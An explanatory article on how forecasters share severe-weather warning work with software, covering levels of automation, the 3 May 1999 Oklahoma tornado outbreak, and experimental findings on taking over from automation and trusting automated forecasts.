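# Forecaster-Computer Interdependence and the Transfer of Control Between Levels of Automation in Severe-Weather Warning Tools

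## How severe-weather warnings are made and what a level of automation is

A severe-weather warning tool is software that a forecaster uses to mark out a dangerous storm, estimate where it will go and alert the people in its path. For decades, forecasters did the first two tasks themselves, while computers drew maps and sent text. Software can now outline a thunderstorm, track it and rate its danger numerically without a forecaster's help. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the work to leave to the computer, and the best choice can change within minutes as a storm strengthens or fades. A transfer of control is a change in who maintains a forecast or some part of it. The forecaster can override the software by taking over a part of the forecast, and later release that part back to the software. Forecaster-computer interdependence is the broader idea that each relies on the other's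 work, so designers have to plan the work of both together.

In the United States, the 122 offices of the National Weather Service (NWS) issue severe-weather warnings. *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) traces the present system of watches, warnings and advisories to the first successful tornado warning, in 1948. A watch means that conditions favour severe storms over a wide area in the coming hours. A warning means that a particular storm is producing a severe hazard or is about to. An advisory, as the term is used in the tests described later, covers a storm that deserves attention but falls short of the severe thresholds.

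### From radar scan to siren

A hypothetical storm is moving east at 50 km/h towards a small town. A Doppler radar sweeps the sky at one elevation angle after another. A full set of sweeps takes roughly four to six minutes in severe weather, though the radar can repeat the lowest sweep more often. Software turns the echoes into maps of precipitation and wind and flags suspicious features, such as rotation or a likely hail core.

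The forecaster then has to judge whether the storm will produce wind of at least 25.7 m/s (58 mph) or hail at least 2.5 cm across, the NWS thresholds for a severe thunderstorm warning. This judgment relies partly on pattern recognition built up over years and partly on a stepwise procedure learned in training. For a tornado warning, the forecaster needs a radar detection or a spotter's report.

If the forecaster decides to issue a warning, they draw a polygon on the map around the storm and the ground it is expected to cross, set an expiry time, check the text that names the hazard and the towns, and send it. They have to do all this in a minute or two, because the storm moves more than 800 metres every minute. In *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018) report that NWS forecasters testing an experimental warning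 tool in 2014 needed between 30 seconds and two minutes to create a forecast.

Warnings go to emergency managers, the local officials who decide whether to sound sirens or move crews into position. Emergency managers told the same researchers that their standard operating plans are based on the forecaster's yes-or-no decision to warn. The better-prepared managers also knew how long each of their actions takes and wanted to know when the storm would arrive. Some of them used the arrival time, rather than the warning, to decide when to act.

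A fixed polygon serves that need badly. Suppose the forecaster issues a 45-minute warning at 4:10 p.m., and the polygon reaches 37 km ahead of the storm. The town, 25 km ahead, has half an hour to prepare. A village 40 km ahead is outside the polygon and gets no warning. If the next polygon comes at 4:50, the village gets eight minutes' notice, although the storm has been heading straight for it for forty minutes. Everyone inside the first polygon receives the same alert, whether the hail is five minutes away or forty. The forecaster can remove areas from the polygon once the storm has passed but cannot add any, so a storm that turns or speeds up needs a new warning. Karstens and colleagues note that a highly dynamic hazard ends up with a series of polygons, which the system also clips at county lines.

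### How to score a warning

Research on warnings often uses three measures. Lead time is the interval between the issue of a warning and the start of the hazard. For example, a warning issued at 4:10 has a lead time of 14 minutes if the first severe hail falls at 4:24. The other two measures are based on hits (a severe event with a warning), misses (a severe event without a warning) and false alarms (a warning without a severe event).

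Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

False-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose an office issues ten warnings in an afternoon and six of them verify, while two other storms turn severe without a warning. If we count one event per warning, the probability of detection is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the false-alarm ratio is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. A more cautious forecaster might have issued five extra warnings and caught one of the two missed storms. Detection would rise to 7 ÷ 8, about 0.88, but the false-alarm ratio would also rise, to 8 ÷ 15, about 0.53, so neither number is very informative without the other.

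Average lead time can also mislead, because it depends on how the office treats misses. If the six hits averaged 16 minutes, the office can report 16 minutes, or it can count the two misses as zero and report 12.

### Probabilistic hazard information and storm objects

Researchers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the NWS, have proposed rebuilding the warning system around probabilistic hazard information (PHI), a frequently updated forecast of how likely a hazard is at each place and time. The village beyond the edge of the polygon would have a probability and an expected arrival time from early on, and both would change as the storm did, instead of going abruptly from no warning to a warning.

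The unit of work in such a system is the storm object, an outlined hazard area with its own identification number. The software or the forecaster carries the object forward from one update to the next. A forecaster can edit its five attributes, which might look like this for the invented storm.

| Attribute | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Shape and position of the outline | An oval 12 km across, its front edge 25 km west of the town |
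| Motion | Speed and direction | East at 50 km/h |
| Motion uncertainty | How far off the speed and direction may be | 10 km/h and 15 degrees either way |
| Probability trend | Chance of severe weather over the life of the forecast | 40% now, 70% in 20 minutes, 20% in 45 minutes |
| Discussion text | The forecaster's reasoning, in words | Hail core growing; rotation weak so far |

The software moves the outline along its motion vector, widens the path to allow for uncertainty and spreads the probabilities over the ground the storm should cross, which appears on the map as a coloured swath. The arrival time at any point depends only on the outline and the motion vector. At 50 km/h, the storm reaches a town 25 km away in 30 minutes; if somebody corrects the speed to 60 km/h, the time drops to 25 minutes. Whoever maintains the outline and motion vector therefore controls the arrival time that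 the emergency manager is waiting for.

The software can also create objects. In the NOAA tests, the automated severe-thunderstorm objects came from ProbSevere, a statistical model that combines satellite, radar and weather-model data to estimate the chance that a storm will produce severe weather. It supplied new outlines about every two minutes.

Forecasters cannot update every object every two minutes when there are many storms. James and colleagues used screen recordings of nine sessions from the 2016 tests, all on archived storms, to time how long forecasters worked on an object before issuing it. The average was about 163 seconds for a severe-thunderstorm object, 189 for a lightning object and 302 for a tornado object, which had no automated draft. Forecasters handled an average of 4.3 tornado objects or 14.5 lightning objects in a session. At those averages, one full round of updates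 would take about 22 minutes for tornadoes and 46 for lightning. This is a rough estimate, because forecasters don't return to every object equally often, but both figures are far longer than two minutes. To update every storm frequently, forecasters need the computer to do much of the maintenance.

### The man-machine mix

Forecasters have long argued about how to divide work with computers. The phrase "man-machine mix" appeared in the title of a conference paper, *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* (Snellman, 1969), which the Weather Service reprinted because some forecasters were worried about their future role. The paper people cite is the later *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), in which Snellman argued that automation was improving forecasts but that the way managers wanted to use it would ruin forecasters.

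Leonard Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the NWS Western Region, wrote about ordinary forecasts for the next day or two. Model Output Statistics (MOS) had begun to turn the output of weather models into ready-made local predictions for these forecasts. A forecaster could work a whole shift by accepting this guidance and putting it into words, without using any meteorology. Snellman called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological cancer" and put much of the blame on incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right.

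His evidence that skill was declining is thin. Forecast scores for Chicago fell slightly over six years and then recovered. He interprets the drop as a sign that forecasters had grown reluctant to deviate from the guidance, but says he needs more information to support this. He also jokes that an earlier improvement might just as well have come from his leaving the Chicago office.

Snellman is more persuasive on what forecasters could still add. From March to September 1976, his region compared human and MOS forecasts for 16 airport terminals. When the cloud ceiling dropped below 1,000 feet, which disrupts flying, MOS had forecast it correctly 11% of the time and the forecasters 28%. Both probabilities of detection are poor, but the forecasters' was much higher. The official scoring procedure nonetheless rated the two about equal, because it did not reflect the differences in the low-ceiling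 categories. Snellman also had his offices ranked every week by how much they improved on MOS rain probabilities, and that winter their margin over MOS widened. One season with a new contest cannot separate skill from motivation, but it suggests that forecasters had not been using all their skill.

He also asked a question that applies directly to warnings: whether forecasters who simply accept the guidance until a critical situation arises can be expected to perform well when it does. He compared this to asking an athlete to perform under pressure without ever practising. His remedy was to have forecasters work with the computer throughout, for instance by calling up the values behind a MOS prediction as well as the prediction itself.

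### Levels of automation

Snellman gave no scale for measuring his mix. A year later, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control unmanned underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A level of automation specifies how much of a task the computer does and how much the person does.

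At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 3 the computer works out the options and suggests one, such as a warning polygon on the forecaster's screen, which the person is free to ignore. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, for example by issuing a finished warning when the forecaster clicks a button. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone, so a warning could go out without the forecaster knowing.

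In his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies that he and Verplank never intended them to.

The scale has two limits that matter for storms. It assigns one level to a whole task, but a storm object has five attributes, and a forecaster may want to write the text and set the probabilities while leaving the outline to the software. It also describes the levels without covering how control moves between them. Undersea engineers of the period knew that this transfer could be awkward. When an operator took over a remote arm from the computer, the position of the control arm in the operator's hand no longer matched that of the working arm, and someone had to realign the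 two before manual work could continue.

Karstens and colleagues adapted the scale to four levels for their warning tool, from fully manual to fully automated forecasts. From watching forecasters use it, they concluded that no single level suited every kind of storm. Forecasters tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones, and they needed to switch levels as storms changed. The resulting design goal was to let forecasters transfer between all the levels "as seamlessly as possible".

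### What "seamless" could mean

Karstens and colleagues do not define the word, and it can bear at least three meanings, which a designer can satisfy separately.

An easy transfer of control between levels could mean one that takes few actions. A forecaster with six storms on the screen cannot spend a minute in menus to take over one outline, so a single checkbox is better than a dialogue with five fields.

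A successful transfer of control could mean that no information is lost. Suppose the forecaster has corrected the storm's motion and written two paragraphs on its hail, then gives the outline back to the software. If the software replaces the whole object with a new one, the transfer has failed even if it took only one click, because it erases the correction and the text, and the emergency manager who was following that storm loses its history.

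Or it could mean that the forecaster still understands the object. After twenty minutes of automated maintenance, an object may come back with every attribute intact to a forecaster who has no idea why its probability rose from 30% to 70%. This is the same problem Snellman illustrated with the unpractised athlete, but it develops within minutes.

The three also require different evidence. The software logs clicks and seconds, and researchers can find what went missing by comparing the object before and after the transfer. To assess understanding, they have to ask the forecaster, during the event or soon after, what the storm is doing and why.

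## The Oklahoma tornado outbreak of 3 May 1999: algorithms as a check on forecasters

By the late 1990s, software could search each radar scan for signs of hail, rotation and tornadoes, but forecasters still made every warning decision themselves. Several storms often needed attention at once, so forecasters had to decide how far to rely on the software. In describing how they did this, Karstens and colleagues cite Andra, Quoetone and Bunting's *Warning Decision Making* (2002), which analyzes how the NWS office in Norman, Oklahoma, handled the tornado outbreak of 3 May 1999. Its subtitle names four influences on the warnings, which are conceptual models, technology, strategy and forecaster expertise. Quoetone, Andra and Bunting had already described the night in a 2000 conference paper, *Warning Decision Making Process During the 3 May 1999 Tornado Outbreak*.

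### The outbreak and the warnings

The outbreak produced 66 tornadoes in Oklahoma and Kansas, according to *The Tornadoes of 3 May 1999* (Speheger, Doswell and Stumpf, 2002). Of these, 58 touched down in the Norman office's warning area in less than eight hours. They came from eight supercells (thunderstorms with a long-lived rotating updraft), one of which produced 20. The worst tornado stayed on the ground for 82 minutes and travelled about 60 km through Bridge Creek, Moore and southern Oklahoma City. It killed 38 people, according to the National Weather Service's official review, *Oklahoma/Southern Kansas Tornado Outbreak of May 3, 1999* (1999).

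Few people expected an outbreak on this scale. Most forecasters expected large hail, strong winds and perhaps a few tornadoes after dark, and early on the office made no unusual plans. Edwards, Corfidi and colleagues, in *Storm Prediction Center Forecasting Issues*, describe the guidance from computer models that day as inaccurate, inconsistent or ambiguous.

Between 4 p.m. and 2 a.m., the Norman office issued 116 county warnings, 70 for tornadoes and 46 for severe thunderstorms. The tornado warnings had an average lead time of 18 minutes, according to the National Weather Service review.

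The review reports an average lead time of 32 minutes for the worst tornado across the four counties it crossed. The lead times for the individual counties were 65, 18, 31 and 13 minutes, so the first county raised the average considerably.

Scores like these also depend on how well people can reconstruct the tornadoes afterwards. Speheger and colleagues had to estimate 20 of the 58 paths from video and eyewitness reports. Twenty months after the event, they merged two supposed tornadoes into one, which is why earlier accounts give 59. They also think some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded. If any of those struck outside a warning, detection rates leave out those misses.

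### How the office divided the work

The office's main strategy was to divide the map into sectors and make different forecasters responsible for the storms in each. At times, forecasters issued warnings from four workstations at once. One colleague only collected and sorted spotter reports, and another watched the software that broadcast the warnings by radio. Two or three people shared the coordinator's job of tracking the whole event, reassigning sectors and asking neighbouring offices to be ready to take over if the tornado hit the building.

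In ten hours, the office sent out 154 warnings and other products, or one every 3.9 minutes. One person could not have analysed the storms properly at that rate. If four forecasters shared the work evenly, each would have had almost 16 minutes per product.

The division into sectors was possible because each new workstation had the same data and warning software. Quoetone and colleagues say that the previous radar display would have made sectors difficult. The staff had also spent months preparing the system. They had written macros that called up radar and satellite images in a useful order, customized the warning templates and added city outlines to the maps. This preparation let them concentrate on the storms that night.

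A conceptual model is a forecaster's mental picture of how a type of storm works, which they use to infer from partial evidence what the storm is likely to do next. Expertise includes having such models and knowing when they apply. Shortly before the outbreak, the Norman staff had completed a drill for a very similar event, in which a violent tornado approached Oklahoma City and each forecaster had to write the warnings.

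### What the radar algorithms detected

Karstens and colleagues name three detection algorithms from the 1990s. The Hail Detection Algorithm searched for strong echoes high in a storm, where the air is below freezing and hail can grow. The Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm searched at several heights for the broad rotation of a supercell, which appears on Doppler radar as air moving towards the radar beside air moving away from it. The Tornado Detection Algorithm searched for a much tighter version of this pattern, between neighbouring radar beams.

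The Norman office also had a more advanced package, the Warning Decision Support System (WDSS), which the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) had developed. The office was a test site for WDSS, according to NSSL's *The Central Oklahoma Tornado Outbreak of May 03, 1999*. WDSS had its own versions of the mesocyclone and tornado algorithms, and it ranked the storms in a table by the threat the algorithms calculated.

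All these algorithms were limited by what the radar could measure. At a distance of 100 km, the centre of the lowest beam is about 1.5 km above the ground and the beam is more than a kilometre wide. A tornado is usually smaller and lower than that, so the software has to infer it from the winds above. This inference can be wrong, because many rotating storms never produce a tornado. The radar also leaves gaps between its elevation angles and cannot scan directly overhead.

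Other errors occur because the radar can measure wind speeds only up to a limit. Air moving faster than that appears to be moving in the opposite direction. Software usually corrects this, but where the correction fails, a strong wind towards the radar can appear right beside a strong wind away from it, which is the pattern that a rotation algorithm searches for. A forecaster can often recognize the error by comparing the image with the next scan or with one from another radar.

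Forecasters at Norman therefore worked mainly from the radar images themselves. Quoetone and colleagues write that the forecasters used the mesocyclone and tornado algorithms as a "safety net". Karstens and colleagues, citing Andra and colleagues, explain that a detection prompts the forecaster to go back and analyse the storm, if there is time. For example, a forecaster might be busy with a tornado in the south of the sector when the software flags rotation in a northern storm that had looked like a hail producer. The forecaster checks the northern storm's velocity images to see whether the rotation continues through several heights and scans, and then decides whether to warn. A false detection takes up a minute of the forecaster's attention, but an automatic warning would have alarmed a town unnecessarily.

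The benefit of using an algorithm as a check depends on whether it and the forecaster miss different storms. If a forecaster misses 10% of dangerous storms, an algorithm misses 30%, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 3% of them. But both depend on the same radar, so a storm that is hard for one to detect is often hard for the other, and the true figure will be higher.

The condition about time is a serious weakness, because forecasters are most likely to overlook a storm when they have too many to watch, which is also when they have the least time to follow up a detection.

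The algorithms at Norman may have guided forecasters' attention as well as checked their decisions. The National Weather Service review agrees that most radar-based tornado warnings rested on images of echo strength and wind, together with a computed estimate of the water in each storm. But it adds that the WDSS tables focused forecasters' attention on the storms that might need a warning. When a forecaster examines the storms before checking the algorithm's output, comparing the two can expose mistakes in either. If the forecaster instead uses the algorithm's ranking to decide where to look, he or she may also overlook a storm that the algorithm underrates.

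### A weakening storm and a silent telephone

Quoetone and colleagues describe a kind of storm in which a forecaster and an algorithm could easily disagree, though they do not report such a disagreement on 3 May. Several times, forecasters have downgraded a tornado warning or let it expire, and a damaging tornado has then hit a populated area. The storm had seemed to be dying, with its top falling, its echo losing structure and its mesocyclone shrinking or gone. But a supercell that produces one tornado after another shows the same signs when it enters its collapse phase, which is when tornadoes are most likely.

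A warning on such a storm might have ten minutes left when the mesocyclone algorithm finds weaker rotation or none on the next scan, and the storm drops down the ranked table. A forecaster who relies on the table will probably let the warning expire and move on to another storm. A forecaster who knows about the collapse phase has two explanations for the same signs and needs evidence to tell them apart, such as the lowest wind scan, a view from a second radar or a report from a spotter near the storm.

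If the evidence remains ambiguous, the forecaster must decide how much certainty a warning requires. Quoetone and colleagues compare this to the standards of proof in a courtroom and say that the required certainty depends on the threat and the possible outcomes. If a town is in the storm's path, a forecaster might reasonably extend the warning on weak evidence.

The algorithm in this example may have measured the rotation correctly. The disagreement is about what weaker rotation means, so a more accurate measurement would not settle it. A safety net would not help either, because it alerts forecasters to detections and does nothing when a detection disappears.

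The staff faced a similar ambiguity in a real decision that night, though the misleading sign came from the telephones. As the worst tornado moved into populated areas, they expected the usual flood of calls from the public and emergency officials, but none came. The silence could have meant that the tornado had lifted or was less severe than it looked, and either would have been a reason to downgrade the warning or soften its wording. Someone checked the phones and found that no calls could get in or out. People all over the country were trying to reach friends and relatives in the area, and the network had failed.

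At 6:57 p.m., the office issued a statement headlined "tornado emergency", a phrase local residents had never seen in a headline before. The forecasters expected the tornado to reach the southwest of the metropolitan area between 7:15 and 7:30. According to a later reconstruction by Speheger and colleagues, it crossed the Oklahoma City limits at 7:12 and entered Moore at 7:22. The forecasters were almost certain of what was happening, largely because they saw it on live television. Second-hand reports could not have made them as certain.

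Experienced forecasters routinely use information that a radar algorithm does not have. In *The Role of Expert Warning Forecasters* (2003), Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues interviewed recognized experts over six months for a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people know and how they think while doing a job. Besides radar data, the experts considered information such as spotter reports, the time of day and how the public was likely to respond. Technology was one of the study's seven themes, which also included teamwork, unusual cases and the forecaster's mental model of a developing storm. Interviews can show what experts pay attention to, but not how much each input improves the warnings.

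### Whether the 1999 case is about interdependence

Karstens and colleagues call for "effective forecaster–computer interdependence" and cite Andra and colleagues (2002) and Hoffman and colleagues (2017) for it. Later authors appear to have read this idea into the 1999 case. The word "interdependence" does not occur in the conference paper by the same three authors as the 2002 paper. Its main theoretical concept is situation awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A National Weather Service training list also places the 2002 paper under decision making and situational awareness.

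The term "interdependence" only loosely describes how forecasters at Norman worked with the detection algorithms. The forecasters made some use of the detections, but their judgment did not feed back into the algorithms. If a forecaster decided that a detected mesocyclone was an error in the wind data, that did not change what the software would detect on the next scan. There was also no control to transfer, because the software never maintained a warning.

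The idea fits the radio broadcasts better. The office needed an automated voice to read out its warnings because recording each one by hand would have taken too long. But of 72 warnings for the areas the radio service covered, the software failed to broadcast 14. Some had three bullet points where the program expected four, and others had a misplaced ampersand, which made it lock up. A staff member watching for failures sent these warnings manually, with delays of less than a minute. The takeover was quick because the failure was easy to see and the remedy was always the same. A forecaster who takes over a storm from software must also work out what the storm is doing, and may have lost track of that while supervising the automation.

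### How far one office's success can be generalized

The outbreak shows that skilled forecasters can issue timely warnings in an extreme event while using algorithms as a backup. It is much weaker evidence that this is the best way to use algorithms, because there is no comparison with the same office working the same storms without algorithms, or with algorithms that drafted the warnings.

The Norman office was also far from typical. Two specialists from the Weather Service's radar support facility, in the same building, came in to help operate a radar display, and their colleagues reset the radar when a communications fault interrupted its data. According to the official review, other offices do not have that level of service. Central Oklahoma also has one of the world's largest concentrations of severe-storm meteorologists and a large network of trained spotters. During the outbreak, amateur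 radio operators alone passed on 75 reports of severe weather.

The storms themselves may have made warning easier. NOAA (2000) put Norman's average lead time seven minutes above the national figure, but the national figure includes storms that are much less organized. Warnings for isolated supercells generally have higher detection rates, fewer false alarms and longer lead times than warnings for short-lived storms. A tornado that stays on the ground for 82 minutes also gives forecasters time to warn counties it has not reached yet. The three authors firmly reject the idea that the night was easy, and the number of simultaneous storms supports their view. Still, a long-lived tornado on live television is much easier to warn for than a brief one hidden in rain at night.

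The authors were also assessing methods that they taught. Kevin Pence, of the Weather Service's Birmingham office, lists Quoetone, Andra and Bunting among the four instructors at the agency's first workshop on warning decisions, in March 1997. Andra was then the Norman office's science and operations officer. Their involvement made the account detailed, but it also gave them a reason to see the result as a success for their approach. Other case studies have the same limitation. Lindley and Morgan (2004), for example, credit situational awareness with helping forecasters make critical decisions during a Texas hailstorm, again on the basis of one event.

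Some broader evidence suggests that WDSS was useful. Johnson (1999) reports that in offices that used it for at least two years, lead times rose from 9 to 17 minutes for tornado warnings and from 16 to 22 minutes for severe-thunderstorm warnings. These gains are large, but Johnson published them in the newsletter of the laboratory that developed WDSS, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of WDSS from that of the new workstations and training the Weather Service was introducing at the same time. Some of the benefit may also have come from the display rather than the algorithms. WDSS showed wind data at full resolution, and the Norman forecasters turned to it partly because their main workstations distorted the image when they zoomed in.

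The Wichita office, in Kansas, had much less to work with that evening. Its radar failed at 7:19 p.m., about an hour before a violent tornado reached the city's suburbs. While the shift supervisor worked on the fault, another forecaster dialled into the radar at Vance Air Force Base. The connection did not feed the newer workstations, so the staff wrote their warnings with older backup software. They still warned the county around Wichita 14 minutes before the tornado arrived. One warning is too little evidence to compare the offices, but it shows that forecasters could give useful notice without most of the tools Norman had.

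## What experiments show about taking over from automation

Taking over a storm object is harder than stepping in for a failed radio broadcast because the forecaster must notice that the software's work needs correcting, learn what it has been doing, reassess the storm, and then decide on a forecast and enter it. Most research on these steps comes from power plants, cockpits and laboratory studies of students, and researchers disagree about how well it applies to skilled people doing their own jobs.

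### Where the time goes

Suppose software has been maintaining a storm object for twenty minutes when the storm splits in two, and the outline follows the weaker half. The object's outline, motion and probability all keep updating, so nothing on the screen looks broken.

The first delay in taking over from automation is in noticing that something is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. She concludes that monitoring has to be done by an automatic alarm, and then asks who will notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

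Next, the forecaster has to find out what the software was doing, including which attributes it was maintaining, whether a colleague changed any of them, and when the outline jumped to the other half of the storm. A person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it weighs more variables, faster, than a person can. Bainbridge's remedy is to make the computer work by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A related design principle, now called automation transparency, is that people should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, goals and activities directly in the interface (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019).

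Rebuilding a mental picture of the process can be the slowest part of taking over. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This gave them predictions and decisions they could use later, which a list of current readings would not have provided. Someone who has to take over at once acts on minimum information, and poor displays make this worse. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan recount in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that nothing showed the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 that a relief valve had stuck open. No instrument showed the coolant level in the core either, so the operators inferred it from another reading, got it wrong and made the accident worse.

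After taking over, the forecaster has to act. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who is out of practice also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. A forecaster waits longer than a plant operator for feedback, because the next full radar scan may be several minutes away.

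In a hypothetical case, the forecaster notices the split after five minutes, spends two minutes on earlier scans and takes one minute to redraw the outline. The take-over lasts eight minutes, during which a storm moving at 50 km/h travels 6.7 km. A log of clicks would understate the length of the take-over because it would record only the last minute.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

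Bainbridge's main argument is that designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate them away, but still need them for the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks. Automation also takes away the routine work that would have kept up operators' skills. When operators do have to step in, something is probably wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

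She adds that the first generation of supervisors can rely on skills from years of manual work, but their successors will never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Simulators help only partly, because they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators at one automated plant seem to have found their own solution by switching the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present.

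Snellman had a similar worry about forecasters who accept guidance until a crisis. Bainbridge explains more fully how the harm would occur, but her paper reviews other people's studies and does not test the argument as a whole. She also makes an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in their normal work. A forecaster who takes over several storms every shift should therefore lose less skill than one in a quiet region who takes over only twice a year.

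*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her criticism to the remedies. It argues that training, procedures and automation all treat variation in how people work as a liability, although none of them would work without that variation.

### Losing track in the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people with a navigation task at different levels of automation. When the system failed, the participants had to decide for themselves. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, in which people receive decisions without working through the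 situation as they would if they had to decide themselves.

Later experiments did not all agree. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a dynamic control task at several levels of automation. This time situation awareness tended to be better at higher levels, and performance after a failure was almost unrelated to the level.

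A 2014 meta-analysis looked for a general pattern by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of a given stage of the work or took on a later stage. The four stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

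The average tau between level of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. More automation helped people until it failed, and then they did worse. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Tau measures only how consistently performance rises or falls with the level of automation, so designers cannot use these averages to predict how many seconds or errors an extra level will add.

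Six experiments compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group. The effect seemed much stronger there, with an average of −0.90, but this is weak evidence for a rule about where to stop automating. Such a rule would matter for warning tools, because the boundary falls between software that estimates a storm's danger and software that drafts the warning.

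### The dispute over realistic work

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In the experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no consistent effect on any outcome.

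Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own study, which compared four levels of automation for operating procedures. Licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room. Routine performance and workload did not change consistently, but situation awareness improved, and the effect was large.

| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau in the meta-analysis (number of experiments) | Tau for the nuclear operators |
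|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 (16) | 0 |
| Performance after failure | −0.34 (9) | No value given |
| Workload | −0.24 (12) | 0 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11) | +1 |

The study contradicts the claim that people always lose awareness as automation increases, but without the missing value, these results cannot show whether the operators would have coped with a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning had been moving towards this position for some time. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator studies going back to 1997. They then set out to test the lumberjack effect directly with expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that features of the simulation and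 its measures limited what the study could show. Three of the four who replied had also written the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own work, but their objection still deserves an answer.

Results from nuclear simulations are also mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload, but lowered situation awareness. These results suggest that higher levels of automation can reduce situation awareness, depending on the task and the display.

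Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels describe complex work well. They quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with a strict hierarchy of levels for the flight deck and then abandoned it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that have no natural order. The separate attributes of a storm object raise the same difficulty.

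### Trust in automated snowfall forecasts

Weather software seldom breaks down completely. More often it produces a plausible forecast that turns out to be wrong, and the user has to judge whether to follow it. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) studied this with 208 students in one experiment and 163 in another.

The students advised an imaginary school that was supposed to close if at least six inches of snow fell. On each of 20 trials, they saw an automated forecast, rated their trust in it, chose whether to close the school, and then learned how much snow had fallen. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. On half the trials, they also saw raw data: a map of the storm and the wind, with symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure.

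In the first experiment, the raw data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen when the weather is hard to predict. In the second, the raw data matched the snow that later fell, so a student who read them correctly could catch the software's mistakes.

By the end, students trusted the more reliable forecaster more, but they followed it only slightly more often. In the first experiment, they followed the 90%-reliable forecaster about 90% of the time and the 70%-reliable one about 85% of the time. Short regards the second figure as too high, which is debatable, because a person who cannot tell which forecasts are wrong does best by following all of them. Always following the 70%-reliable forecaster gives 70% correct decisions, while following a random 70% of its forecasts and rejecting the rest gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

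When the forecaster was 90% accurate, students in both experiments made worse decisions than they would have by always following its advice. They also estimated its error rate at 16% in one experiment and 18% in the other, but the true rate was 10%.

Seeing the raw data did not significantly improve students' decisions. In the first experiment, students who saw the data made slightly worse decisions. In the second, they followed the forecasts less often, mainly when reliability was low, but their accuracy did not change significantly, so their extra rejections must have helped about as often as they hurt. Even so, about four in five students preferred having the data, and most wrongly thought the forecasts that came with it were more accurate.

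Some of these differences may come from the materials, since each condition had its own fixed list of forecasts. The students also had to guess how to weigh the symbols, and several found them confusing. Trained forecasters can read radar images far better than the students could read the symbols, so the raw data behind a storm object would probably be more useful to them. The experiment does show that people can see the evidence without recognizing an error in it. It provides little evidence about the later steps of a take-over, because the students had no running task to resume and no storm was moving while they thought.

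### Mode errors and who starts the change

A person can also make a mode error, which is giving a command that suits the mode they believe a system is in, and that might have been correct a moment earlier, when the system is in another mode.

A possible example is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. According to the human-factors company SA Technologies, the crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

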